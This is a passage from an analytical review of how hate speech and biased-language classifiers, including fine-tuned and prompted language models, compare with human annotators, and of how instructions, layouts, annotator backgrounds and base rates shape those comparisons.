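Fine-tuning moves a model's answers towards the labels it is trained on. This removes more errors than it adds if those labels are closer to the experts' than the model's original answers were, but the model loses correct answers if the labels are further away. The unmodified model flagged too much text, and fine-tuning on the research assistants' labels lowered its rate to the experts'.

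Training on the activists' labels shifted the model too far. The activists' agreement statistics imply that they called about 30% of comments harmful, and the model flagged 31%, so it seems to have picked up their high threshold. Their alpha was the second highest of the five groups, so annotators can agree fairly well with each other and still produce poor training labels. Umansky and colleagues conclude that useful labels need a balance of precision and recall as well as consistency.

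Random labelling errors should harm a model less than a consistent bias like this, because they don't all push it in the same direction. That may be why the citizen scientists' labels, which were not very consistent, changed the model's F1 so little. The Prolific workers labelled too few comments as toxic for Umansky and colleagues to calculate the workers' agreement on that category, and the model trained on their labels never classified a comment as toxic.

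The research assistants' labels reduced the model's false alarms from 106 to 40, but the number of harmful comments it missed rose from 12 to 39. Umansky and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a gain in precision without a notable loss of recall. Among the hateful comments, every fine-tuned version most often missed attacks on nationality, a category that included skin colour and origin. The false alarms were often harsh but legitimate criticism of politicians or social groups.

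The finding that only better annotators help is less secure than it looks in the table, partly because the prompts differ. The unmodified model scored 0.79 with the two-step instructions that the annotators used, whereas the fine-tuned versions answered a one-step prompt. The supplement gives the unmodified model an F1 of only 0.54 on the one-step prompt, but this counts its "toxic" answers as "harmless". Counting them as harmful, as the study does for the fine-tuned versions, gives 0.75. Compared with that score, the labels from Prolific workers and citizen scientists seem to improve the model slightly instead of making it slightly worse, although a difference of 2 points could easily be chance. The three-way task supports the finding better. With the same prompt throughout, the unmodified model scored 0.56, the version trained on research assistants' labels 0.71, and the other four between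 0.47 and 0.59.

A bigger problem is that the error counts for each fine-tuned version add up to 494, so the test appears to include the 250 comments that the model had trained on, about half the total. A model that had memorised its training labels would score exactly as well on those comments as the group that supplied them. This alone could make it seem that more accurate annotators train better models, and it could also explain why the best version (0.83) came so close to the research assistants (0.84). Scoring only the other 244 comments would show how much the model had learned. Even at face value, fine-tuning brought the model level with three trained people but did not take it past them.

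### GPT-4 and OpenAI's moderators

Training made a similar difference in an older comparison. In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed that platforms let the company's then most capable model apply their content rules. The procedure had three steps:

1. Policy experts write a rule, pick a small number of examples and label them according to the rule. OpenAI calls these labels a golden set.
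2. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. Where the two differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguities in the rule and rewrite it. They repeat the last two steps until they are satisfied.

OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with human moderators. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, the model did about as well as lightly trained moderators, while well-trained moderators beat it in every area tested, though often by a small margin. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* also reports that experienced moderators did best, but says that GPT-4 outperformed the lightly trained ones.

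The third step could favour the model, because the experts rewrite the rule wherever GPT-4 misreads it. After several rounds, the rule may suit GPT-4 better than it suits people. If the experts then test the model on the examples they used for rewriting, its score will also be too high, because the rule was revised to fit those examples. A fair test would use new examples and give moderators the final version of the rule and time to learn it.

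The policy experts have an authority that the Swiss experts lack, because they wrote the company rule they are interpreting. They can forget a clause or contradict themselves, but nobody else is in a better position to say what they meant. Their labels are a good standard for whether moderators follow the policy, but they don't show whether the policy captures what is hateful. A model that agreed perfectly with these experts would inherit any blind spots they have.

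Experienced moderators outperformed GPT-4 in 2023, but that is weak evidence about the models of 2026 because GPT-4 is now several generations old. The comparison's design is still useful. It scored moderators with different levels of training separately, which showed that GPT-4's rank depended on how well the moderators had been trained.

### Tests in other languages

Few recent tests repeat this design, in which separate experts judge people against a model. The test on German newspaper comments in the previous section comes close, but the professionals' labels initially served as the reference. Those labels were tested alongside the model's only when Weber and colleagues had people re-read the disputed comments.

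Other studies compare models with each other, using human labels as the standard. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025) tested open models such as LLaMA and Qwen in eight languages other than English. On most of the real-world test sets, prompted models did worse than fine-tuned encoders, which are smaller transformers such as BERT. That is a reason to fine-tune when labels in the language are available, but it doesn't show whether a native speaker would have done better than both.

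*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 prompted models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. The models labelled each comment as harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful. They did poorly, especially on comments about sensitive groups. GPT-4o mini, for example, had an F1 of 42.4% on comments about politicians. Larger models were not reliably better than small ones.

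A model can recognise that a comment is harmful and still be marked wrong, so these low scores do not mean that the models missed more than half of the hate. Five of the six labels describe overlapping kinds of harmful comment. One comment in the dataset demands that a named official be beaten with shoes and thrown out of an organisation. Its reference label is "violence", so a model that answers "harassment" is marked as wrong as one that answers "not hateful". A moderator deciding whether to remove the comment wouldn't care much whether it was labelled "violence" or "harassment".

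Hasan and colleagues also had 55 people label 100 of the texts, but used the answers to set pass marks for the models. To get the top mark for classification, a model needs an F1 and a kappa of at least 85%, and its answers must barely change when the prompt gives it a different identity, such as female instead of male. That standard is demanding, given that the three Swiss experts, who had an easier choice between harmful and harmless, reached an alpha of 0.76 with each other before their discussion. Scoring the 55 people individually on the same 100 texts would show whether a typical Bangla speaker could pass.

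*Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (2025) suggests a more limited role for models in this kind of study. The language models' labels often disagreed with human annotators' labels on individual texts, even by a measure that allows for the task's subjectivity. But when the researchers used the models' labels to rank several hate speech classifiers, the order was similar to the one human labels produced. As the previous section explained, independent label errors leave a ranking unchanged. The method would be riskier if one of the classifiers was closely related to the model that made the labels, since the two might share mistakes. For the same reason, it would be a poor way to compare classifiers with people.

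### How often the experts agreed

Experts do not always agree with each other, and the Swiss study reports this unusually openly. Its three experts all gave the same answer to the harmful-or-not question on 82% of the comments (alpha 0.76) and to the three-way question on 76% (alpha 0.73). They were clearly more consistent than anyone else; the research assistants' alphas were only 0.51 and 0.44.

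We can use these figures to estimate how a single expert would have scored, if we assume that discussion never overturned a unanimous answer. The experts split two to one over whether a comment was harmful on 18% of comments. If they always settled on the majority's answer after discussion, each expert was wrong on a third of those comments on average, for an accuracy of 94%. If they always settled on the dissenter's answer, each was wrong on two-thirds, for an accuracy of 88%. The true figure is somewhere between the two.

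| Harmful or not | Accuracy against the final labels |
|---|---|
| One expert before discussion, on average | 88–94% |
| GPT-4o-mini trained on 250 research assistants' labels | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini, unmodified | 76% |

The experts' range is inflated because each expert helped decide the final label. An equally qualified outsider would probably score lower. Still, the estimate suggests that the best version of the model had not reached the level of one of these experts.

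Discussion also changed many labels. Of 69 disputed comments that at least one expert had first called hate speech, 47 ended up as hate speech, 8 as toxic and 14 as harmless. Of 55 others that at least one expert had considered harmful, 30 ended up as harmless. Discussion like this is good for catching careless mistakes, but where the experts firmly disagreed, the final label may depend on who argued best.

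A cautious researcher would report scores against such labels twice, once for all comments and once for those on which the experts agreed from the start. If a model does worse than people only on the disputed comments, the gap may reflect differences of opinion, but if it does worse on the unanimous ones, it is making mistakes that all three experts would recognise. Umansky and colleagues acknowledge that there is no absolute truth about these comments, but they report each model's results only against the final consensus.

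### Finding the biased word

*Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) compared a program with crowd workers at finding the biased word in a sentence. Each sentence came from Wikipedia, which asks its editors to write from a neutral point of view (NPOV), and an editor had later changed one word to make it more neutral. The program and the crowd workers saw the original sentence, and the right answer was the word the editor had changed.

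A sample of 100 edits contained two broad kinds of bias. In 57 of them, the editor removed loaded or one-sided language, such as "McMansions" for large homes. The other 43 concerned how believable a statement seemed. For example, "claimed" casts doubt on what someone said, unlike "stated". This second kind would also include "The minister finally admitted that the tax had failed".

The program was a logistic regression, like the classifier of Wikipedia comments described earlier. It estimated how likely each word was to be the biased one and picked the most likely one. Its inputs included the word's grammatical role, its neighbours, and whether it appeared in published lists of hedges, subjective words or verbs that presuppose a claim is true, such as "realize". It learned from 1,843 sentences that editors had corrected.

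For the human baseline, ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read each of the 230 test sentences. They first saw Wikipedia's definition of a biased statement and two examples. They earned $0.30 for every ten sentences, which took about four minutes. Recasens and colleagues discarded answers from people who failed a simple test of English and attention.

| | First choice is right | Right word among the top three |
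|---|---|---|
| Ten workers combined | 37.4% | 59.1% |
| Program | 34.3% | 58.7% |
| One worker, on average | 30% | – |
| Words on Wikipedia's list of words to avoid | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Random word | 2.2% | 9.1% |

The program beat the average worker but not the ten workers combined. The combined workers led by seven sentences out of 230, but the sampling error is about 6 points either way, so the test can't reliably separate the two. Recasens and colleagues modestly describe the program as performing almost as well as people, though someone comparing it with individual workers could have called it superhuman in 2013.

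The program also had information the workers lacked. One of its most useful inputs was how often editors had changed the same word for neutrality in earlier versions of the same article, whereas workers saw only the sentence. Giving workers the article's history, or removing this input from the program, would make the comparison fairer.

Every sentence in this test came from a correction, and the workers knew that it contained a biased word. The test therefore measures how well people and programs locate bias that someone has already found. An editor checking a real article must also decide whether each sentence is biased, and leave the neutral ones, which are the majority, alone. The test is easier than editing in that respect, but harder in another because the right answer is a single word.

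### Whether an edit proves bias

Recasens and colleagues took their edits from articles that had been part of a neutrality dispute. They kept changes whose comment mentioned "POV" or "NPOV", and dropped long rewrites, tiny spelling corrections and changes that only added a link. They tested on sentences with one such edit, which changed a single word.

This filter is sensible, but an editor writes one comment for a whole revision, which can include both a neutrality fix and a stylistic one. Some of the "biased" words may therefore only have been clumsy. One worker complained that some of the biases seemed "very slight if existent at all".

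The editor may also be wrong, or may have taken a side in the dispute. An editor replaced "pointed out" with "said" in one article, and an editor replaced "states" with "points out" in another. Recasens and colleagues explain that both changes can be right. "Pointed out" implies that the claim is true, which is neutral if nobody reasonable disputes the claim and biased if only one side accepts it. The right verb depends on the facts of the topic, so a reader who doesn't know them can only guess. An editor who has them wrong can introduce bias while claiming to remove it.

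The workers' agreement with one another is further evidence that the editors were doing something different. Two workers chose the same word 41% of the time, but a worker matched the editor only 30% of the time. If the editor had been just another reader, the two figures should have been about equal. In one sentence, about Christians who "eschew orthodox theology", "eschew" was the top choice of both the workers and the program. The editor had changed "orthodox" to "mainstream trinitarian", presumably knowing enough about the subject to realize that these groups would not accept that their theology is unorthodox. The editor probably noticed a problem here that the workers missed, but on other sentences the workers may have been right to choose a different word.

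Researchers could tell these cases apart by keeping only the edits that survived later revisions, or by showing the sentence to a few other experienced editors to see whether they pick the same word. They could also accept more than one answer, since Recasens and colleagues note that many of the words the program wrongly chose could be biased in another context.

### Biased sentences in Wikipedia and the news

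Later research has mostly classified whole sentences instead of finding the biased word, and human scores have become rare. Hube and Fetahu (2019), in *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, trained a neural network to recognise biased statements and reached a precision of 0.917, far higher than methods based on word lists. Precision does not measure how many biased statements the network missed, and the comparison is with other programs, not human readers.

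In 2021, Spinde and colleagues published BABE, a widely used dataset of 3,700 news sentences that trained annotators, not crowd workers, labelled for biased word choice. The team's best fine-tuned classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.804, which measures how well it reproduces the annotators' labels. Testing whether it beats people would require giving the same sentences to readers who had not helped to label them, such as working news editors.

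In 2024, Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether prompted language models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality rule. On a set with equal numbers of biased and neutral edits, the models classified 64% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models found bias too often and others too rarely. The models did better at rewriting. They removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes that the editors had not.

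Crowd workers then compared the rewrites and more often judged the models' versions more neutral than the editors'. The models' additional changes were unnecessary by the editors' standard, but the crowd workers seem to have liked the result. The same model rewrites can therefore rate worse or better than those of Wikipedia's editors, depending on whether editors or ordinary readers judge neutrality.

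## How instructions and the choice of annotators change the human score

The wording of a question, the length of the rules, the layout of the screen and the background of the readers all affect how people label a text. Researchers have measured these effects by changing one factor at a time and keeping the texts the same. Some of the effects are larger than models' leads over people in published comparisons, so the same model can appear "superhuman" or not depending on these factors.

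### A short definition and a full set of rules

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 20 German tweets about refugees to 56 people. They randomly chose 25 people to see Twitter's two-sentence definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, while the other 31 relied on their own idea of hate speech. The definition did little to increase agreement. Agreement (alpha) was between 0.18 and 0.29 across both groups and all the questions, and it was not consistently higher with the definition. People who saw the definition called 32.6% of the tweets hate speech, compared with 40.3% for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

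The definition did make people want to ban more tweets. Those who saw it wanted Twitter to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't. Those who saw it also gave the same answer to "Is this hate speech?" and "Should Twitter ban it?" 96% of the time. They seem to have accepted that Twitter should remove whatever met its definition, but they still disagreed about which tweets met it.

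Röttger and colleagues, who proposed the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation, tested longer rules in an accompanying experiment. They randomly divided 60 crowd workers in the UK into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They chose tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so the texts were harder than average.

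| What the group received | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about "the criteria for hate speech", with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no better than those who gave their own views, and the disagreements within each group were about much the same tweets. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with few instructions tend to apply their own opinions, even when asked for an objective judgement.

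These agreement figures also limit the average score readers could get if they were graded against the majority answer of their own group. In the first group, that average must be between 75% and 86%. It is highest if disagreement is spread evenly over the tweets, and lowest if some tweets split the group in half and the rest are unanimous. In the group with detailed guidelines, the average must be between 94% and 97%. A classifier that matched 90% of the majority labels would therefore beat the typical reader in the first group but not in the group with detailed guidelines, even though both groups labeled the same tweets and came from the same pool of readers.

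High agreement means that people can apply the guidelines consistently, which is what a platform needs from a policy, but it does not prove that the guidelines are right. Röttger and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose the one view the guidelines express, and that this choice may leave out the views of marginalised people.

*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) reports a similar gain from a much more mechanical rule. A tweet counts as toxic only if it is aggressive and explicitly aimed at someone else, so swearing at one's own bad luck does not count. Two students trained to apply the rule agreed on 92.5% of 400 tweets (kappa 0.75), compared with 76.5% (kappa 0.52) for two students without it. The trained pair both studied linguistics, unlike the other pair, so some of the gain may come from the people rather than the rule.

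Hou also compared all four students with the dataset's original labels and found that none of them matched the labels better than chance. This is weak evidence that careful people with a clear rule can score badly on a public dataset, because the agreement is suspiciously low. When Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers rate tweets from the same dataset in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, the ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the original labels. An unusual sample or a mistake in matching labels to tweets might explain Hou's result.

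### Five layouts for the same 3,000 tweets

The order of the screens can change people's answers even when they read the same definitions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 US crowd workers to one of five layouts. After the same tutorial, all the workers decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Each of 3,000 tweets received three answers in every layout.

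| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

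The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. In the last two layouts, workers used each label less often when it came in the second round, possibly because they were tired.

Suppose a dataset's reference labels come from annotators who used the first layout, and its human baseline from annotators who used the fourth. One group labels 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech and the other 33.5%, so their answers must differ on at least 6.7% of the tweets, however carefully everyone reads. A classifier's lead of a few points over the human baseline could therefore come entirely from the difference in layout.

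The actual differences were larger than this minimum. When Kern and colleagues took the majority answer in each layout and compared the layouts in pairs, alpha for hate speech was only 0.48 to 0.60. Some of this disagreement would occur even if the layout stayed the same, since a majority of three often changes when three other people vote. A second panel for one of the layouts would have shown how much, but the experiment did not include one.

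Kern and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets and tested it on the other 750. The classifiers did not score best on labels from the layout they were trained on, which suggests that they did not learn that layout's quirks. The five sets of classifiers agreed with each other (alpha 0.75 to 0.84) much more than the five sets of majority labels from the human annotators did.

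This result limits how much of a model's lead can be attributed to what it has learned about a dataset. A classifier can learn a convention tied to wording, such as treating a certain phrase as hateful. It can also learn to flag less text overall if the difference is large enough, as GPT-4o-mini apparently did after training on the Swiss activists' labels. But small effects of layout and tiredness are hard to predict from the text, and with about 2,000 tweets the classifier seems to have averaged them out.

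### Information about the writer

People can also change their answer when they learn who probably wrote a text. African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among, but not limited to, Black Americans, and it includes words that outsiders may mistake for insults. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%.

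They tested the effect of this knowledge on 1,351 tweets. One group of crowd workers saw only the tweet. A second group also saw a program's estimate of the tweet's dialect, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race. Five workers in each group rated every tweet.

| Share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
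| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. They don't necessarily mean that the workers understood the tweets better. About 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. One line of context changed about a tenth of the answers to the first question.

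Annotators of the usual datasets were not told a tweet's likely dialect. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on one of these datasets. Among tweets that the annotators had not labelled offensive, it flagged 46% of those in African American English (AAE) as offensive, but only 9% of those in the English more typical of white Americans. A moderator who knows the dialect would mark fewer of the AAE tweets as offensive, but would score lower as a result on a test labelled by the same kind of annotators.

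Klu and Sethi (2023), in *TIDE*, gave annotators information about the words instead of the writer. They built a program that finds terms for social groups and marks what kind of group each refers to, such as a religion or a nationality. It can also mark whether people use the term to demean the group. At least ten people then rated the toxicity of each of 298 news comments in three versions of the task. Compared with the comment alone, agreement rose by 10% when annotators saw the type of group and by 14% when they also saw the note on demeaning use. (These are relative gains in AC1, another measure that corrects for chance.)

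Better agreement here could mean that more people recognised an unfamiliar slur, or that more people followed the hint. Kern and colleagues warn that annotators who review a suggested label may rely on it too much, and a note that a term is "pejorative" nearly suggests the answer. Klu and Sethi also used only comments for which the program's notes matched earlier human labels, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a note is wrong. A baseline with such notes would measure people working with a tool, so the fair comparison would be with a model that receives the same notes.

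### Readers with different backgrounds

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) varied only the raters. They formed three pools of US raters: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had selected two-thirds of the comments for mentioning African American or LGBTQ people.

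On average, the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and not significantly different from those of the African American pool. But on about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average rating was at least one point higher or lower than the control pool's on a four-point scale. In one of these comments, the writer sarcastically predicted that people would call a man who shot two police officers "mentally ill" instead of a terrorist "because he's white". All five control raters called it toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another writer remarked that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called that comment toxic, and no control rater did.

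Any two panels of five people will differ by a point on some comments, and without a second control panel we can't tell how much of the 12% is chance. There is some evidence that identity matters, because 71% of the comments in that 12% mentioned one of the groups, compared with about 50% of those on which the pools' averages were equal. But raters within each pool may also disagree more about comments that mention identity. All the raters had passed a test with fixed right answers before the study, which may have made the pools more alike than the public is.

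Goyal and colleagues then trained a BERT classifier on each pool's ratings and measured its AUC on public tests. On HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test hate speech classifiers, the LGBTQ pool's classifier did best (0.79), followed by the control pool's (0.75) and the African American pool's (0.71). The order was reversed on Civil Comments, whose labels come from a general crowd: the African American pool's classifier scored 0.91, the control pool's 0.90 and the LGBTQ pool's 0.87. Perspective, which had far more training data, scored higher than all three on Civil Comments (0.97) and lower on HateCheck (0.66). Which classifier does best therefore depends on the test's texts and on whose labels it uses, and the same is presumably true of human readers.

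*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, reports a much larger survey that compares many traits at once. In it, 17,280 US crowd workers each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments on a five-point scale, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of them. That share would be higher for ordinary posts, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately collected many comments on which people were likely to disagree.

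With other traits held constant, the odds that someone called a comment toxic were:

- 1.84 times as high if religion was very important to them as if it was not important
- 1.64 times as high if they were LGBTQ
- 1.48 times as high if they had been a target of toxic content themselves
- 1.33 times as high if they were a parent
- 0.78 times as high if they had seen others become targets

Men and women did not differ significantly. If one person flags 30% of comments, someone with 1.64 times the odds flags about 41%. That gap is smaller than the odds may suggest, but it is enough to change a human baseline, especially one that is based on three or five people.

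Kumar and colleagues also looked for the Perspective threshold that best separated the comments people wanted to see from those they did not. One threshold for everyone was right 37% of the time, while a separate threshold for each person was right 68% of the time, a relative gain of 86%. Separate thresholds for demographic groups added at most 21%. This suggests that people within a group differ a lot, so a reader's age or religion is a poor guide to which comments they want to see.

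The size of the gain from personal thresholds is less convincing. The single threshold flagged far too much, and by the same figures a filter that removed nothing would have been right about 60% of the time. Kumar and colleagues also seem to have chosen each person's threshold on the same 20 comments they used to measure its accuracy, which would make personal thresholds look more accurate than they would be on new comments.

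Annotators' attitudes may matter as well as their group membership. In the first part of *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, 857 US adults rated how competent, friendly, helpful and violent they considered eight social groups, then labelled 56 posts that mentioned these groups. For each extra point of competence on an eight-point scale, people labelled about 3% more posts about that group as hateful, so someone who gave a group the top rating would label about 23% more posts about it as hateful than someone who gave it the lowest. The study can't show that the stereotype caused the difference.

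The second part of the study used posts labelled by 18 trained research assistants, and the pattern was different. The assistants were less likely to apply the hate label to posts about groups stereotyped as competent. The researchers think that trained annotators may look especially for attacks on the usual targets of hate. The two parts are hard to compare because the second measured stereotypes from the way words occur together in Wikipedia, not from the annotators' own opinions. Still, training may change which groups readers are alert to, as well as making them more careful.

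*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that the Perspective classifier's scores for posts with anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs than to those of annotators who scored low. Using the high scorers' ratings as a test's reference labels would improve Perspective's result on such posts and worsen that of a reader who recognised more of the racism.

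Most of these experiments over-represent contested texts, which makes the choice of readers look more important than it is for ordinary posts. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) uses posts that contain no slurs or threats and look like ordinary policy arguments to an outsider, but that someone from the targeted group would plausibly read differently. It therefore describes its effect sizes as an upper bound. The human score on randomly chosen posts would depend less on who the readers are, since most people agree that posts such as "What time does the match start?" are harmless.

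### The same answer, right and then wrong

Ross and colleagues mention "the refugees will live off our money" as a sentence that is hard to classify. It makes a sweeping and perhaps unfair claim but contains no insult or threat. In an invented example, Reader E considers the sentence unfair but not hateful, and takes two tests that include it.

The first test asks for personal opinions, and six of its ten annotators answered "not hateful". E answers "no" and gets the point.

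The second test has twelve pages of guidelines. Under one clause, claiming that a protected group lives at everyone else's expense is abuse, and refugees are a protected group. The test's annotators studied the clause and all labelled the sentence hateful. E receives only a summary, which defines hate speech as abuse targeting a protected group. E decides the sentence is not abusive, answers "no" again and loses the point.

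| What E reads first | E's answer | Reference label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about E's own view | not hateful | not hateful | right |
| A one-sentence summary of the rules | not hateful | hateful | wrong |
| The full guidelines | hateful | hateful | right |

A classifier fine-tuned for the second test is not given the clause either, but it can learn to flag the sentence if its training data includes 60 posts about refugees and taxpayers' money, nearly all labeled "hateful". It can learn unwritten conventions in the same way, such as how the annotators usually treated sarcasm.

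Such cases can change the ranking even if they are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test texts depend on a clause like this one. E labels 92% of the other 900 correctly and the classifier 90%. On the 100, E labels 40% correctly and the classifier 85%. E's total is 828 + 40 = 868 and the classifier's is 810 + 85 = 895, so the classifier scores 2.7 points higher overall despite being slightly worse on the other 900. If E reads the full guidelines and then labels 80 of the 100 correctly, E's total rises to 908 and E outscores the classifier.

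### What equal treatment would require

Real moderators also work from written rules, and a platform needs their decisions to follow its policy. A moderator who ignores a clause because of a private opinion is making a mistake, so E arguably deserved to lose the point. This is a good argument for prescriptive tests, but it does not justify a baseline from people who never saw the policy. Moderators read the whole policy, practise applying it and can ask a colleague about a difficult case, so a crowd worker with a one-paragraph summary is a poor stand-in for them.

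Human baselines can match real moderation conditions more closely than most do. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators applied a coding scheme based on Twitter's policy when the tweets appeared. The researchers hid four examples with known labels in each batch, two of them hate speech, and sent the batch back if an annotator got any of them wrong. This catches inattentive annotators, but not those who misunderstand a difficult clause.

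A fair human comparison depends on the kind of model. A prompted model and a person new to the task can work from the same rules and examples, much as the models and crowd workers did in RAFT. A classifier fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples should be compared with people who have read the full guidelines and practised on texts from the training set, seeing the correct label after each answer. Nobody can practise on as many examples as a classifier is trained on, but a few hundred may be enough to learn the main conventions. Researchers could report the human score before practice, after 50 texts and after 200. If the classifier's lead shrinks quickly, most of it came from familiarity with the dataset.

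Both sides should also see the same context and answer the same question in the same format. If that is impossible, the researchers can at least state the difference. A company deciding whether to replace its moderators could also reasonably test both sides as they would actually work, with moderators free to look up the conversation and the classifier limited to the text. The result would show which arrangement makes fewer mistakes, but not whether the model would do better than people given the same information.

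Instructions also affect how well prompted models perform. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini label 1,200 machine-written statements about six minority groups. The simplest prompt only assigned the model an identity, either from the group the statement was about or from a majority group. For statements about Muslims, for example, the model took the role of a Muslim or a Catholic. With the targeted group's identity, the models matched the human labels more closely for all six groups. A researcher who tries ten prompts and reports the best one, but gives people a single set of instructions, therefore favours the model. For a fair comparison, the researcher would need to try as many sets of instructions with people, using texts that are not part of the test.

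Few publications give enough detail to check any of this. A 2025 position paper by Wei, Paskov and colleagues, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, offers a checklist for a baseline's design, participant recruitment, execution, analysis and documentation. Wei and colleagues used it to review 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and models.

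The documentation for a hate speech test should include the full instructions, screenshots, the amount of practice and feedback, the context available to the readers and to the model, and the readers' relevant backgrounds. The RAFT paper describes much of this, but the published accounts of Hateful Memes leave even the readers' training unclear.

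## Accuracy on posts as they occur on platforms

Most of the datasets described so far contain a far higher share of hateful text than a platform does. About half of the Hateful Memes test set is hateful, and the Swiss experts considered 48% of their newspaper comments harmful. Researchers choose texts this way because a random sample would be almost all harmless posts. On Twitter in September 2022, only about 3 tweets in 1,000 were hateful. This share, the base rate, strongly affects a classifier's precision (the fraction of its flags that are right), so precision on a balanced test can differ greatly from precision on a platform.

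### One classifier at four base rates

Take a classifier that flags 80% of hateful posts (its recall) and 2% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). If a share *π* of all posts is hateful, its precision is

0.80*π* / (0.80*π* + 0.02(1 − *π*)).

| Hateful posts per 100,000 | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 97.6% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,980 | 28.8% |
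| 500 | 400 | 1,990 | 16.7% |
| 290 | 232 | 1,994 | 10.4% |

The classifier has the same error rates in every row, but in the last three, harmless posts are so common that the 2% it wrongly flags outnumber all the hateful posts. With 500 hateful posts per 100,000, it would have to cut its false positive rate to 0.4% for half of the posts it flags to be hateful. That is possible on some tasks. The Wikipedia classifier reached a precision of 0.63 at a base rate near 1%.

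The same arithmetic applies to people. In the third row, a moderator who recognises 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 450 posts correctly and 995 wrongly, for a precision of 31%. A classifier's low precision on random posts is therefore not evidence that people would do better. To find out, researchers would have to score people on the same posts.

### 540,000 tweets from one day

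The largest representative test so far is *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, published in April 2026. It sampled from all 375 million public tweets and retweets of a 24-hour period beginning on September 21, 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. The samples covered eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four countries whose Twitter users write mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). For each language and country, the study drew 30,000 original tweets at random and another 15,000 in proportion to the likes, replies and shares they received in those first ten minutes.

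Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. A tweet was hateful if it incited violence against a protected group or directly attacked one, and offensive if it was abusive or profane without targeting such a group. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful.

Across the eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful, with rates from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. That amounts to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day. About one in twelve of these was violent.

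Five months later, 144 of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples (20.4%) were gone. Twitter probably removed fewer than that, because some users may have deleted their own tweets. Twitter's account suspensions explain 8.6 of those 20.4 percentage points. By comparison, 56% of scam tweets and 50% of tweets with adult content had disappeared. Twitter suspended users who had posted a hateful tweet in the sample at almost the same rate as the others (8.4% and 8.2%). Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate. Twitter changed owners a month after the tweets appeared, but the researchers think the old moderation team made most of these decisions.

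The 20.4% reflects the combined effect of software, user reports, moderators and company priorities. It is not a human baseline, because moderators can't remove tweets that never reach them.

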